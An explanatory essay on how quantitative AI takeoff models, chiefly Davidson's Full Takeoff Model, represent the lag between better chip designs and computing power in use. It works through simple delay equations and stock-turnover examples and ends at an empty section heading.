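# How quantitative models of AI takeoff represent hardware production lags

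## From a better chip design to computing power in use

AI takeoff is the period when AI goes from doing a modest share of human thinking work to doing all of it, or from having a noticeable effect on economic growth to having an enormous one. Economists and AI researchers have built models to estimate how long this period would last, which is hard because AI would by then be doing part of the research that improves AI, so progress would lead to further progress. Some of that research improves software and some improves computer chips, but a better chip design adds no computing power until the chips are made and installed. The production lag is the time between a gain in chip design and its use in a large part of the world's AI hardware.

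How much the lag matters depends on how long the takeoff lasts. According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the median takeoff lasts 3.6 years in that model, a simulation that Tom Davidson developed and the research institute Epoch AI programmed. A lag of a few months would matter little over that period, but with a lag of three years, most of the chips that AI helps to design would come into use only after the takeoff had ended.

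### The stages of production

Suppose an engineer, or an AI system working as one, finds a circuit that performs the same multiplications using less silicon. A chip of the same size can then hold more of these circuits and do more arithmetic per second, but data centres get no faster until chips with the new circuit are made and installed. *Supply Chain Aware Computer Architecture* (Ning, Tziantzioulis and Wentzlaff, 2023) models the time it takes to create a chip as the sum of design, tapeout, fabrication and packaging times.

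Designers first turn the circuit into a complete chip design, written in a programming language for hardware, and test whether it works correctly at the intended speed. Ning and colleagues use a constant for this phase of each design instead of a formula, because a processor with many identical cores may need only one core designed, while a chip with few transistors may need many rounds of design to meet its energy target.

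Tapeout is the last phase before manufacturing. Software turns the chip's description into logic gates, places the gates and routes the wires between them, and engineers check the layout against the rules of the factory and process that will make the chip. An error can force them to repeat the phase. Tapeout takes longer when more of the transistors have never been verified before, and the time rises steeply as the manufacturing process gets finer. A small change to an existing chip should therefore get through sooner than a new architecture, because the team can reuse blocks it has already verified.

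The foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs, then uses the layout to make masks, which are stencils for printing the circuit onto a silicon wafer with light. Processing a batch of wafers layer by layer takes months. Cutting, testing and packaging take weeks more. The package of a modern AI processor also holds stacks of fast memory, which usually come from a different manufacturer. Packaging cannot begin until every die (the bare piece of silicon) has arrived, so Ning and colleagues use the slowest die's fabrication time as the fabrication time for the whole chip. A memory shortage likewise holds up processors that are otherwise finished.

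Packaged chips still have to be installed in a data center. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of economic growth with a detailed account of computing hardware, lists what a large training cluster requires besides processors: cooling, power delivery, high-speed links between the chips, and the people and software to operate the cluster. Installation takes weeks or months if a building with spare power is available, but the wait can be years if the site must first be built and connected to the grid.

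How long the factory stage lasts also depends on how many chips one wants. Ning and colleagues write it, in essence, as

production time = (wafers needed ÷ wafers the foundry makes per week) + weeks one batch spends on the line

and they add a similar division, wafers already in the queue over weekly output, for the wait before production starts. The time on the line is the same for ten chips as for ten million. The division grows with the order, and in mass production it becomes the bottleneck. The first working chip is thus a poor guide to the production lag, which ends only when the new design makes up a large part of everything installed.

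Most of the results are best cases, with the queue set to zero unless otherwise stated, even though lead times at foundries almost doubled during the chip shortage that began in 2020. Foundries also guard their production data, so outsiders can't check the absolute values.

### Gains that fit existing factories, and gains that do not

The factory needs only new masks to make the smaller circuit in the example. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay on how AI could speed up its own development, mentions this sort of work at NVIDIA, which designs AI chips but doesn't manufacture them, as hardware progress that doesn't require refitting factories. This is the quickest kind of hardware gain, but producing the wafers still takes months.

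Other gains come from the manufacturing process itself. Smaller transistors may require new machines, and only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, builds the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that the most advanced processes need. The foundry has to fit the new technique into its production lines and then learn to use it well. A new process produces more faulty dies, as Ning and colleagues point out, so a customer must order more wafers to get the same number of working chips. Forethought expects it to take months to bring new technology into the factories and many months to produce a stock of chips with it.

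If the new tools do not fit into the existing buildings, or the existing lines already run full, the foundry needs a new chip factory, or fab, which takes years to build. Forethought defines better chips from the same number of factories as chip technology, and additional factories as chip production. The distinction is less clear in practice, since a new generation of transistors often arrives together with a new fab to make it. A model that uses one number for the production lag averages over gains that need a new set of masks and gains that need a new fab.

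### The hardware feedback loop

Chips matter to takeoff because they are part of a feedback loop. AI systems running in a data centre can do the work of chip designers. Their research makes new chips more efficient, so the same money buys more computing power, which runs more AI designers or more capable ones. In each cycle, new chips must be designed, manufactured and installed in data centres, so the production lag limits how fast the loop can run.

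Modellers summarise chip quality in one number, hardware efficiency, which is the amount of computing per year that one dollar of newly bought hardware can perform. They count computing in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that AI runs on. In *GATE*, Epoch AI calculates hardware efficiency for NVIDIA's H100, a standard AI training chip when the paper appeared. An H100 cost about $30,000 and could perform 3 × 10²² FLOP per year, or 10¹⁸ FLOP per year per dollar. The compute stock is the total capacity of all AI hardware installed at a given time, also measured in FLOP per year.

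According to its *Description*, the Full Takeoff Model divides capital, human labour and computing power among three activities: producing goods and services, hardware research and software research. The output of these activities in one time step determines how much capital and computing power are available in the next, and how much of the work AI can do. Hardware research therefore competes with the other two activities for computing power, which it later helps to increase.

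Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), which explains the model, estimates from the record of graphics processors between 2006 and 2022 that each doubling of cumulative spending on semiconductor research coincided with about five doublings of hardware efficiency. Other periods since 1970 give values from about four to seven. These high returns are a good reason to take the loop seriously, but they come from human researchers with laboratories and test equipment. An AI workforce would mainly add thinking, and Forethought expects the returns to thinking alone to be lower.

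The loop can also run through more chips of the same quality. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* argues that a chip that costs about $2 an hour to run but does the work of a human knowledge worker could earn $20 or even $200 an hour, and that such returns would draw trillions of dollars into chip production. The argument is persuasive about demand, but demand does not by itself shorten the months it takes to process a wafer or the years it takes to build a fab. Davidson accordingly assumes that once governments and investors grasp what AI could earn, the world's supply of computing power will depend on how quickly the industry can design and manufacture chips, rather than on willingness to pay.

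### Why software gains arrive sooner

A better training algorithm gets more out of each operation, and every chip already installed can run it. Modellers define effective compute as compute multiplied by software efficiency, so doubling software efficiency doubles the effective compute of the entire stock. A gain in hardware efficiency, however, applies only to chips bought afterwards. Epoch AI builds this difference into the equations of *GATE*.

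Suppose a country owns 100 units of compute and buys 20 more each year. Software that is twice as efficient immediately makes the 100 units equivalent to 200. Chips that provide twice as much compute for the same money only raise the yearly purchases from 20 units to 40. The country then owns 140 units instead of 120 after one year, and 300 instead of 200 after five years, a 50% gain that is still smaller than the immediate doubling from software. The gain from better chips spreads faster if purchases grow from year to year or if owners scrap old chips quickly.

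Software also has a lag, though a short one. Forethought estimates that training a new leading model takes about three months. Improvements that developers add after training take less time.

### Takeoff speed, and three ways to represent the lag

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from a specified level of capability or economic effect to a specified higher one. The two levels differ between models, so "a takeoff of three years" means little unless the reader knows both.

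Davidson mostly measures takeoff from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could readily automate all of them. A cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could in principle do remotely or that the human brain does. A plumber's cognitive tasks include working out what is wrong and deciding how to fix it, but not turning the wrench. Davidson weights each task by what people earned from it in 2020. "Readily" means that the necessary workflow changes would pay for themselves and that an organisation could make them within a year if it gave them priority. Fully automating a task also requires enough computing power to replace everyone who does it. Under this definition, developers therefore need the compute stock to train a capable system, and users need it to run enough copies.

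Davidson's other measure is the time it takes yearly growth in world output to rise from 5% to 20%, compared with roughly 3% in recent years. It measures AI's effect on the economy, so it also depends on regulation, physical equipment other than chips, and how hard it is to fit AI into existing businesses. For that reason, Davidson trusts his forecasts of capability more. The same assumption about chip production can lead to quite different takeoff speeds under the two measures.

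A simplified calculation in his report shows how hardware efficiency affects the length of takeoff. Suppose that, with the algorithms of 2020, training some weaker AI would take 10³⁰ FLOP and training AI that can do all cognitive tasks would take 10³⁶, a million times as much. If spending on training grows at 30% a year, hardware efficiency at 40% and software efficiency at 40%, the rates add up to 110% with continuous compounding, and the gap closes in about 13 years. Without the hardware gains, the rate is 70% and the gap takes almost 20 years to close. A production lag adds less time than that difference, because chips that engineers designed before the takeoff keep arriving throughout it. The lag postpones only the extra gains from AI's own work on hardware.

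Modellers can represent this lag in three ways, which they can combine. With a fixed delay, a better design has no effect for a set number of years. With stock turnover, a better design improves only new chips, so its effect grows as they gradually replace and outnumber the old ones. With an adjustment cost, the faster buyers expand the compute stock, the more they pay for each unit they add.

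## What a delay does to a loop in which AI improves its own hardware

The production lag recurs in every round of the hardware loop, so its total effect is harder to guess than the wait for a single chip design. A few one-line equations show how much the lag slows growth. They are illustrations with invented numbers, not results of any published takeoff model. They leave out money, workers and physical limits to isolate the effect of the delay.

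### A fixed delay in the hardware loop

Let x be the world's AI research capacity, in arbitrary units, and suppose that it grows only through better chips. If new chips came into use the moment AI had designed them, the rate of increase, written x', would be proportional to x itself:

x'(t) = r x(t)

The constant r is the strength of the loop. With r = 2 a year, capacity grows at a continuously compounded rate of 200% a year, so it multiplies by 7.4 every year and doubles about every four months.

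Now suppose that each design takes d years to reach the data centres. The chips arriving today are then the work of the AI that existed d years ago:

x'(t) = r x(t − d)

This can be solved one delay at a time. In an example with r = 2 and a one-year delay, capacity x stays at 1 until the loop starts. All the chips that arrive in the first year were designed when capacity was 1, so x rises in a straight line from 1 to 3. The chips that arrive in the second year were designed during the first, as capacity rose from 1 to 3, so x reaches 7. It reaches 16.3 after three years and 38.3 after four, compared with almost 3,000 after four years without the delay.

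Mathematicians call this procedure the method of steps. *Probabilistic Properties of Delay Differential Equations* (2019) explains that it works because the delayed term is already known within each interval one delay long, which leaves an ordinary differential equation to solve. *Analytical solution of the Sommerfeld-Page equation* (2023), a physics paper, applies it to the case r = 1 and d = 1. The solution is a straight line in the first interval and a parabola in the second, and the kink at the start smooths out over later steps.

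In the example with r = 2, capacity multiplies by 3 in the first year, then by 2.33, 2.33 and 2.35, so it soon settles into steady exponential growth. To find the steady rate g, insert x = e^(gt) into the equation and divide both sides by e^(gt):

g = r e^(−gd)

The factor e^(−gd) is the size of AI d years ago as a fraction of its size today. The delay therefore weakens the loop in proportion to how much AI grew during the delay. Since g appears on both sides, the equation needs a numerical solution. The results for r = 2 and the three delays in Davidson's Full Takeoff Model are as follows.

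| Delay | Growth rate g, per year | Yearly multiplication | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 7.4 | 4 months |
| 1 year | 0.85 | 2.3 | 10 months |
| 2.5 years | 0.53 | 1.7 | 16 months |

The first year of delay cuts the growth rate by more than half, and adding another 18 months cuts it by much less. When growth is slower, less of it happens during the wait, so extending the delay has a smaller effect on the growth rate.

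The same mechanism makes the growth rate g of a delayed loop depend only weakly on the loop's strength r. With a one-year delay, raising r tenfold from 2 to 20 raises g only from 0.85 to 2.2. When g is 0.85, the AI of a year ago, which designed today's hardware, was 43% as large as today's AI. When g is 2.2, it was only 11% as large, and 20 × 0.11 is 2.2. This smaller relative size offsets most of the increase in r. Without any delay, r = 20 would mean a doubling every 13 days.

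Taking logarithms of the growth equation gives gd = ln(r/g), so growth rises roughly with the logarithm of r. With a one-year delay, another tenfold increase, to r = 200, brings g to 3.9, and no tenfold increase can add more than 2.3. In a strong loop, halving the delay therefore raises growth more than doubling r does. With r = 20 and a one-year delay, halving the delay raises g to 3.5, while doubling r raises it only to 2.7. With r = 2 and the same delay, doubling r has a slightly larger effect, raising g to 1.20, compared with 1.13 from halving the delay. A modeller who believes that AI would be very good at designing chips thus has more reason to worry about the assumed lag than one who expects modest gains.

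All this assumes that research never gets harder. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) drops that assumption. In its model, an improvement in AI makes later research more productive after a delay d, but immediately uses up some of the easier discoveries. The ratio of the first effect to the second is called the reproduction number, R. Small improvements amplify from one cycle to the next if R is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. The length of the delay doesn't change this threshold, but it does affect how fast improvements amplify. As research throughput rises, their growth rate approaches a ceiling of ln(R)/d, because higher throughput increases both the benefits and the difficulty of the remaining problems.

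For example, with R = 2 and a delay of one year, the ceiling is 0.69 a year, or one doubling per delay. If discoveries get harder at a rate that alone would shrink an improvement by 100% a year, continuously compounded, the improvement grows at 0.37 a year. Ten times the throughput raises that to 0.63, and no further effort can raise it above 0.69. Burtsev's delay covers the entire cycle from one AI system to its successor rather than chip production specifically, but the same algebra applies to any slow step. His ceiling suggests that the simpler equation, in which growth can keep rising slowly forever, understates how much a delay limits a strong loop.

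### Adding a software loop

AI also improves its own software, which needs no new chips. This is partly why *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on software.

To include both loops, give the software loop a strength s and no delay, and the hardware loop a strength h and a delay d:

x'(t) = s x(t) + h x(t − d)

The steady growth rate then solves

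g = s + h e^(−gd)

| Delay in the hardware loop | Growth with weak software (s = 0.2, h = 1) | Growth with strong software (s = 3, h = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 4.0 |
| 1 year | 0.70 | 3.05 |
| 2.5 years | 0.49 | 3.00 |

With weak software, a delay of 2.5 years cuts the growth rate by almost 60% and lengthens the doubling time from 7 months to 17. With strong software, the same delay cuts the growth rate by a quarter and lengthens the doubling time from 2.1 months to 2.8. The software term s stays in the equation however long the delay is, so a delay can remove at most the hardware loop's contribution, h.

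In the second case, the first year of delay removes nearly all of that contribution. Capacity growing at 3.05 a year multiplies by 21 in twelve months, so the chips that arrive today are the work of AI with one twenty-first of today's capacity. The hardware loop then adds 0.05 to the growth rate instead of 1. Fast software progress makes the hardware loop nearly irrelevant, so it matters little whether chips take one year or three. The lag greatly affects takeoff speed only if progress from software alone would be slow.

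Software has delays too. If the strong software loop had a delay of three months, roughly one training run, the growth rate with a one-year hardware delay would fall from 3.05 to 1.97. This drop is slightly larger than the one caused by the one-year hardware delay, which lowered the rate from 4.0 to 3.05. Chan and colleagues mention possible ways around long training runs but find no direct evidence on how much such time-intensive steps would slow progress.

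A more serious objection is that the equation adds the two loops, which assumes that software research can continue at full speed on the chips already installed. But researchers need chips to run the experiments that test their software ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes acceleration as self-sustaining when AI can speed up its own progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. A software loop that is self-sustaining in this sense would keep its strength s even if no new chips arrived. If software research needs a growing supply of compute, s depends on hardware, and a hardware delay can slow the software loop as well. The claim that a delay removes at most h from the combined strength of the loops would then be false.

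Researchers have not settled which of these is closer to the truth. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. It is unclear whether experiments must grow this way. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at the largest scale, but researchers already extrapolate from very small runs and could get better at it. So a long hardware lag is compatible with a fast software-driven takeoff only if small experiments remain informative.

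### Growth that would reach infinity

So far the growth rate has been constant once the loop settles. Some models of AI research have a growth rate that itself rises as AI improves, because the research workforce expands faster than ideas get harder to find. The simplest equation of this kind is

x'(t) = x(t)^(1+ε)

where ε is a positive number. Dividing by x shows that the growth rate is x^ε, which increases with x.

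The solution to such an equation reaches infinity at a definite date. With ε = 1 and a start at x = 1, growing from 1 to 2 takes half a year, from 2 to 4 a quarter of a year, and from 4 to 8 an eighth. There are infinitely many doublings, but together they take one year. For other positive values of ε, each doubling takes 2^(−ε) times as long as the one before, so the total is also finite. With ε = 0, all doublings take equally long, so x grows exponentially and never reaches infinity.

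Ichida (2026), in *Criteria for memory-induced blow-up in distributed delay differential equations*, sets out a general test for whether a growing quantity x becomes infinite in finite time, then extends it to delayed equations. If x grows at a rate F(x), it takes time dx/F(x) to grow by a small amount dx. The sum of these times from the starting value to infinity is how long x takes to become infinite. If the sum is infinite, x stays finite forever. For F(x) = x^(1+ε) and a starting value x₀, the sum is 1/(ε x₀^ε).

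Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, apply this kind of equation to AI software, using central estimates from the supplement to Chan and colleagues' paper, which give ε = 0.39. If capability initially grows at a rate equivalent to doubling every 4.5 months, the equation reaches infinity after 16.7 months. Li and colleagues present this as an illustration, not a forecast. The infinity marks the point where the equation stops applying and is not meant literally.

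Now put a delay on all of the self-reinforcement:

x'(t) = x(t − d)^(1+ε)

The method of steps shows that x can no longer reach infinity in finite time. During the first interval of length d, the right-hand side depends only on past values of x, which are finite, so adding it up over the interval gives a finite result. That result supplies the right-hand side for the second interval, and so on. Any date lies a finite number of intervals ahead, so x is finite on any date, however short the delay.

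A model without a singularity can still have an abrupt takeoff. With ε = 1, a one-year delay and a capacity x of 1 up to the start, x is 2 after one year, 4.3 after two, 13 after three and 78 after four, so the growth factor rises each year. Li and colleagues prove a similar result for a model in which the research workforce depends on earlier AI capability, while the difficulty of finding new ideas depends on current capability. Capability never becomes infinite in that model, but its logarithm grows exponentially, doubling about every 6.4 months with a three-month delay and their central estimates. This is far faster than exponential growth, in which the logarithm rises only linearly.

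Their proof does not extend to systems with an additional feedback channel that acts instantly, as they point out themselves. Such a channel can bring the infinity back. Take

x'(t) = a x(t)^(1+ε) + (a delayed hardware term)

The hardware term is never negative, so x always grows at least as fast as it would through software alone. Since software alone would take x to infinity in finite time, x must reach infinity no later than that. *A note on blow-up solutions for a scalar differential equation* (2022) generalizes this into a test for equations that contain both the present and a delayed value of x. The test replaces the delayed value with a constant and checks whether the resulting equation can reach infinity in finite time. If it can for some constant, so can the full equation. The converse also holds under certain conditions.

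Suppose software and hardware each contribute half of x², x starts at 1, and capacity was also 1 before the start. Then x reaches infinity after one year with no delay, about 1.6 years with a one-year delay on the hardware half, and two years with no hardware loop. Even an indefinite delay to the hardware loop cannot push the date beyond two years, just as a delay in the exponential case could subtract no more than h.

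It therefore matters how strong the software loop is, which is an empirical question. Chan and colleagues summarise its strength as the returns to research effort, which must exceed 1 for progress to accelerate after full automation. They cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. These favour acceleration but are very uncertain. Li and colleagues, citing the same work, report a 90% interval of 0.73 to 2.09 for one of them. At the lower end of that interval, software progress on its own would fade, and any acceleration would have to come from hardware or other inputs, with their delays.

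The argument that a delay prevents infinity also depends on every gain having to wait some minimum time before it has an effect. *Memory-induced blow-up solutions and their dynamical transitions in distributed delay differential equations* (Ichida, 2026) studies delays that are spread out, so that a little of the effect arrives immediately and the rest follows at an exponentially declining rate. It proves that x' = x^(1+ε) still reaches infinity in finite time when x on the right-hand side is replaced by an average of its past values, weighted in this way. For ε = 1, a starting value of 1 and an average delay of one year, a numerical solution reaches infinity after about 3.5 years, whereas with a fixed one-year delay x remains finite at all times. The spread-out delay allows this because x eventually becomes so large that even the small part of the effect that arrives immediately drives explosive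 growth.

Chip production has a minimum delay because a batch of wafers spends months on the line. If hardware is the only feedback loop, any minimum delay above zero prevents growth from becoming infinite in finite time. Two models with the same average lag can still differ in whether simulated growth becomes infinite, because they can give the lag different mathematical forms.

### Stock turnover

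The gradual replacement of old chips also produces a spread-out delay. Suppose the world's compute stock grows by 70% a year and 30% of it wears out each year, both continuously compounded. Owners must then buy new chips at a yearly rate equal to 100% of the stock, 70% for growth and 30% for replacement. Now suppose that new chips start to provide ten times as much computing power per dollar, that buyers can get them immediately, and that spending stays on the path it would have taken anyway.

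The chips already installed wear out at 30% a year, while the stock on its old path would have grown at 70%. After t years, the old chips would therefore make up a fraction e^(−t) of the stock on that path. Newer chips would make up the remaining 1 − e^(−t), and these now provide ten times as much computing power. Adding the two parts gives the size of the stock relative to its old path:

e^(−t) + 10 (1 − e^(−t)) = 1 + 9 (1 − e^(−t))

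The stock is three times as large as on its old path after three months, 6.7 times after one year and 8.8 times after two. Half of the gain arrives after 0.7 years and 90% after 2.3 years. If the first new chips took a year to come out of the factory, the whole increase would happen a year later, and half of the gain would arrive after 1.7 years.

The number of years until half of the gain arrives is 0.69 divided by the sum of the stock's annual growth rate and its annual rate of wear. If the stock did not grow and 30% of it wore out each year, half of the gain would take 2.3 years to arrive. If it grew at 200% a year with the same wear, half would arrive in under four months. Rapid growth keeps most of the stock young, so turnover speeds up during a boom in chip purchases, whereas a fixed delay stays the same. Such booms are when faster turnover is most likely to matter in a takeoff model.

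The two forms of lag can also lead to different growth rates in a loop. In the example with 70% growth and 30% wear, the average delay before the gain arrives is one year. If a hardware loop has an exponentially spread delay with that average, the factor e^(−gd) in the first growth equation gives way to 1/(1 + g), and the steady rate solves

g = r / (1 + g)

For r = 2 this gives g = 1.0, compared with 0.85 for a fixed delay of one year, so the choice between them hardly matters. For r = 20 it gives 4.0 compared with 2.2, because some chips arrive early and speed up the loop, which cannot happen with a fixed delay. This comparison holds the speed of turnover constant, although faster growth would speed it up. The average lag is therefore nearly all one needs to know about the delay in a modest hardware loop, but in a strong one it also matters how soon the first improved chips arrive and how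 spread out the rest are.

The example's least realistic assumption is probably that spending stays on its old path. Buyers who can get ten times as much computing power per dollar may well want to spend far more. How much sooner the gain then arrives depends on the cost of expanding quickly, which *GATE* includes.

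## Davidson's Full Takeoff Model: a fixed delay of one year

The Full Takeoff Model (FTM) combines a fixed delay with stock turnover. Davidson's best guess for the delay is one year. The model also limits how quickly the number of chips can grow. Davidson does not describe this limit as a lag, but it has the same physical causes, and over a takeoff of a few years it can hold back computing power as much as the one-year delay does.

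### From research to a better design

Three things feed hardware research in the model: people, AI systems, and physical capital such as laboratories and test equipment. The *Takeoff speeds report* combines them in a formula:

I = K^0.3 × L^(0.7(1 − f)) × C^(0.7f)

I is the research done in a year, K is physical capital, L is the number of human researchers, and C is the effective compute that runs AI researchers. The fraction f is the share of the field's cognitive tasks that AI performs. C has no effect on I when f is 0, and L has none when f is 1. Doubling C raises I by 13% when AI performs a quarter of the tasks and by 62% when it performs all of them.

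Automating hardware research usually has to wait for a training run large enough to produce a capable AI. Running enough AIs to replace the researchers is rarely the obstacle, because the field employs relatively few people.

AI cannot replace the physical capital, which has an exponent of 0.3 to reflect its share of research costs. Davidson takes this share from data on research in general, where labour accounts for about 65% of spending and perhaps as much as 90%. Chip research may well need more equipment than the average field. If so, AI researchers would achieve less than the formula implies.

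The formula simplifies the simulation. In the formula, enough of one input can always make up for a shortage of another. According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the simulation uses functions with a constant elasticity of substitution, which let a modeller set how easily one input can replace another. Tasks that AI cannot yet do can then become bottlenecks. Davidson also reserves a constant share of hardware research for raw computing power, which more or faster chips can speed up but better algorithms cannot. A lag in chip production therefore also slows the research behind the next generation of chips.

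To turn research into hardware efficiency, H, Davidson uses a standard law from growth economics:

H = H₀ × (Q / Q₀)^r

Q is all the research done so far, and Q₀ and H₀ are the starting values of Q and H. The exponent r is the number of times H doubles when Q doubles, and Davidson sets it at 5.2, based on the record of graphics processors. Even with returns this high, ideas get harder to find, so each doubling of H takes about 14% more research than the one before. Davidson also lowers r towards zero as chips approach physical limits. When r reaches 1, each doubling takes twice as much research as the last. He did not investigate how far current chip technology can go, so this ceiling is a cautious adjustment to the historical trend rather than an engineering estimate.

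Because H depends on all past research, it responds slowly when spending rises. Davidson expects governments and companies to "wake up" at some point to how much AI could earn. Human-funded hardware research would then grow at about 17% a year. He uses continuously compounded rates throughout. His evidence includes the growth of research spending at NVIDIA (19% a year from 2016 to 2021) and of American defence research (15% a year from 1950 to 1962). The growth could continue until research spending reached 3% of world output.

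Suppose yearly research has long grown at 4%, so that cumulative research also grows at 4% and H grows 5.2 times as fast, at 21%. If yearly research then starts to grow at 17%, H is growing at only 30% after three years and 55% after ten, still well below the eventual 88%. Davidson puts this lag at more than ten years. It occurs before any chip goes into production, and for research by humans it is much longer than the adoption delay. He worries that the model is too conservative here, because it lets spending grow faster after the wake-up but not jump.

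If AI researchers suddenly made yearly research ten times as large, cumulative research in the same example would grow at 40% a year instead of 4%, and H would double every four months. In Davidson's own example, doubling H takes a million researcher-years and two million human-level AIs are available, so the doubling takes six months. He calculates that such doublings would keep getting shorter if r, multiplied by the 0.7 share of research that AI can take over, exceeds 1. His values give 3.6, which leaves a wide margin even if r has fallen somewhat by then. But he gives this result less weight than the equivalent one for software, because the time needed to produce chips would slow any such acceleration in hardware.

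### Where the delay enters

The report describes an "optional lag between designing new chips and beginning to manufacture them". In symbols, this amounts to:

yearly addition to the compute stock = X(t) × H(t − d)

X(t) is yearly spending on chips at time t, and H(t − d) is the hardware efficiency designers had reached d years earlier. The compute stock is the sum of each year's additions, minus the chips owners have scrapped. The equation translates Davidson's description and is not taken from the model's code. On this reading, the delay lowers the efficiency of the chips on sale but not the number people buy, and designers keep improving H while earlier designs await production.

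In the model's web interface, the parameter is named "Hardware adoption delay" and defined as "Years between a chip design and its commercial release". It has three standard values.

| Value | Delay | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 0 years | Existing production lines can make the new design almost at once |
| Best guess | 1 year | An average over gains that need a new fab and gains that do not |
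| Conservative | 2.5 years | The time it takes to build a new fab |

The report defines the lag as ending when manufacturing begins, while the interface defines it as ending when the chip goes on sale, after months of wafer processing and packaging. The model has no other parameter for those months, so the one-year delay has to cover them. A delay of zero would mean that chips were in use the day their design was finished, which is impossible even when an existing production line can make them, so it is better to treat zero as a limiting case.

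A one-year delay matters more when designs are improving faster, so its effect grows from minor early in a takeoff to severe near the end. If H doubles every three years, roughly its recent pace, chips on sale after a one-year delay are 21% less efficient than the newest designs. If H grows at 88% a year, they are 59% less efficient. If AI researchers double H every four months, the newest designs are eight times as efficient as anything on sale.

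Epoch AI also ran the model thousands of times with randomly drawn parameters (Monte Carlo analysis). According to the code repository for Epoch AI's *Full Takeoff Model*, a parameter's aggressive, best-guess and conservative values are the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of its distribution. Delays longer than 2.5 years therefore have only a 5% chance in the Monte Carlo analysis.

A delay of 2.5 years seems too low if many gains need new fabs, since Davidson cites estimates of two to five years for building one elsewhere in the report. The narrow distribution makes more sense if it describes the average delay across all gains. If gains that could use existing fabs arrived immediately and all others took 2.5 years, an average delay of one year would mean that 40% of gains needed a new fab. If a new fab took four years, the share would be only 25%.

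Using a single average delay also weakens the hardware loop, because it leaves out the gains that would arrive early. Suppose AI's research capacity grows continuously at 100% a year. With a uniform one-year delay, the designs now going on sale come from an AI workforce 37% as large as today's. If 60% of gains arrive at once and the rest after 2.5 years, the weighted average is 63% of today's workforce, although the average delay is still one year.

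### What a reader asked, and what Davidson answered

In a comment on Davidson's post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023) on the online forum LessWrong, a reader asked whether the model had another parameter for the time it takes, after a chip's release, to manufacture hundreds of thousands of copies and build a supercomputer from them. Davidson replied that it did not, but that after the delay it still takes months or years for the new chip to make up a significant fraction of the world's computing power.

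That extra time comes from stock turnover. In estimating the world's computing power, Davidson assumes that the stock is twice yearly production. Suppose a new chip provides twice as much computing power for the same money. In one year, buyers add as much computing power in new chips as the whole old stock contains, so the new chip makes up half of the total. Including the adoption delay, it reaches that share two years after its design was ready. A chip that is only 30% better takes about 18 months after its release to reach half of the stock, while one that is ten times better takes less than three months. These figures leave out the growth of purchases and the scrapping of old chips, both of which would shorten the wait.

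The full production lag in the FTM is longer than the one year in the web interface. The part due to turnover shrinks when chips improve by large steps, while the fixed delay stays the same. Davidson says that tracking the hardware stock separately from yearly production makes takeoff only slightly slower.

Turnover captures the time it takes to buy enough chips for a supercomputer, but not the time it takes to build a data centre and connect it to power. The model has no separate parameter for that wait, so the one-year delay has to cover it too.

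The reader also asked about the factories that make chipmaking machines. If hardware efficiency rose quickly and substantially, toolmakers might have to build new factories before chipmakers could equip theirs, and a new fab would take longer than the model assumes. Davidson agreed, and explained that the one-year figure averaged over improvements that do and do not require new fabs. This explains the best guess of one year, but the conservative value of 2.5 years still allows only for the fab itself. Building tool factories and then fabs could easily take longer.

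The reader asked whether longer delays would change the relative importance of hardware and software for takeoff. Davidson replied that additional delays would make software matter more.

### How fast the number of chips can grow

In the compute stock equation, the delay affects H but not X, the spending on chips. Davidson limits X separately. He expects it to grow at about 22% a year after the wake-up, and would be surprised by a rate below 10% or above 40%. He calls his investment estimates "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data".

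| Evidence | Growth per year | Davidson's reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue of the semiconductor industry | 6–18% | Demand would be much higher after the wake-up |
| Revenue of TSMC, a contract chipmaker | 14–29% | One company can hire experts from its rivals, but demand would be higher |
| Munitions production in the Second World War | 20–45% | The supply chain for chips is much more complex |
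| Number of fabs, if it doubles in the time it takes to build one | 14–35% | Doubling this quickly seems too optimistic |

He gives the industry's revenue the least weight. From the other three rows he takes ranges of 15–30%, 20–30% and 10–25%, whose midpoints average about 22%. TSMC's staff grew at only 8% a year while its revenue grew much faster, and he doubts that a company could sustain 30% growth in output for long without hiring faster. The munitions comparison is limited because many wartime factories were converted from existing ones, and conversion would not work for the most advanced chips.

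At 22% growth a year, annual chip production doubles about every three years. If chip spending started at $550 billion, the report's figure for the semiconductor industry's yearly revenue, it would take 13 years to reach Davidson's ceiling of 10% of world output, about $10 trillion. The growth rate matters much more than the ceiling because the simulation usually produces AI that can do all cognitive tasks before spending gets that high.

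This limit on spending growth works like a second production lag, because new fabs must be built before supply can meet a sudden rise in demand. Davidson uses fab construction time both for the conservative adoption delay and as evidence for how fast spending can grow. The delay only postpones better chips, so it would have no effect if designs stopped improving, whereas the limit on spending growth restricts the supply of all chips, including old designs.

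The spending assumption can matter more than the delay. Over three years, yearly chip production grows 1.3-fold at a rate of 10%, 1.9-fold at 22% and 3.3-fold at 40%, so production differs by a factor of about 2.5 between the two ends of Davidson's range. If hardware efficiency doubles every three years, a one-year delay makes the chips on sale less efficient by a factor of only 1.26. The delay matters more once AI researchers are improving designs very rapidly.

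For simplicity, Davidson treats growth in spending as growth in the number of chips and ignores the rise in prices that a surge in demand would cause. His 22% is therefore a guess about how quickly factories can expand, not how much buyers will offer, because paying more for the same chip adds no computing power.

In the model, AI can raise the 22% growth rate of chip spending only by speeding up the wider economy. If AI lifts the growth of world output from 3% to 5%, Davidson adds the same two percentage points to the growth of chip spending, for a total of 24%. In the simplified version of the model, AI has to automate about 45% of cognitive tasks before its contribution exceeds the original 22%, compared with about 25% of tasks for hardware research. Davidson calls this treatment conservative, because if computing power were in high demand, people would probably direct AI systems towards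 building fabs and getting more out of existing ones. If so, the FTM makes chip production grow too slowly late in the takeoff, which could offset an adoption delay that is too short.

### Growth that does not wait for new chips

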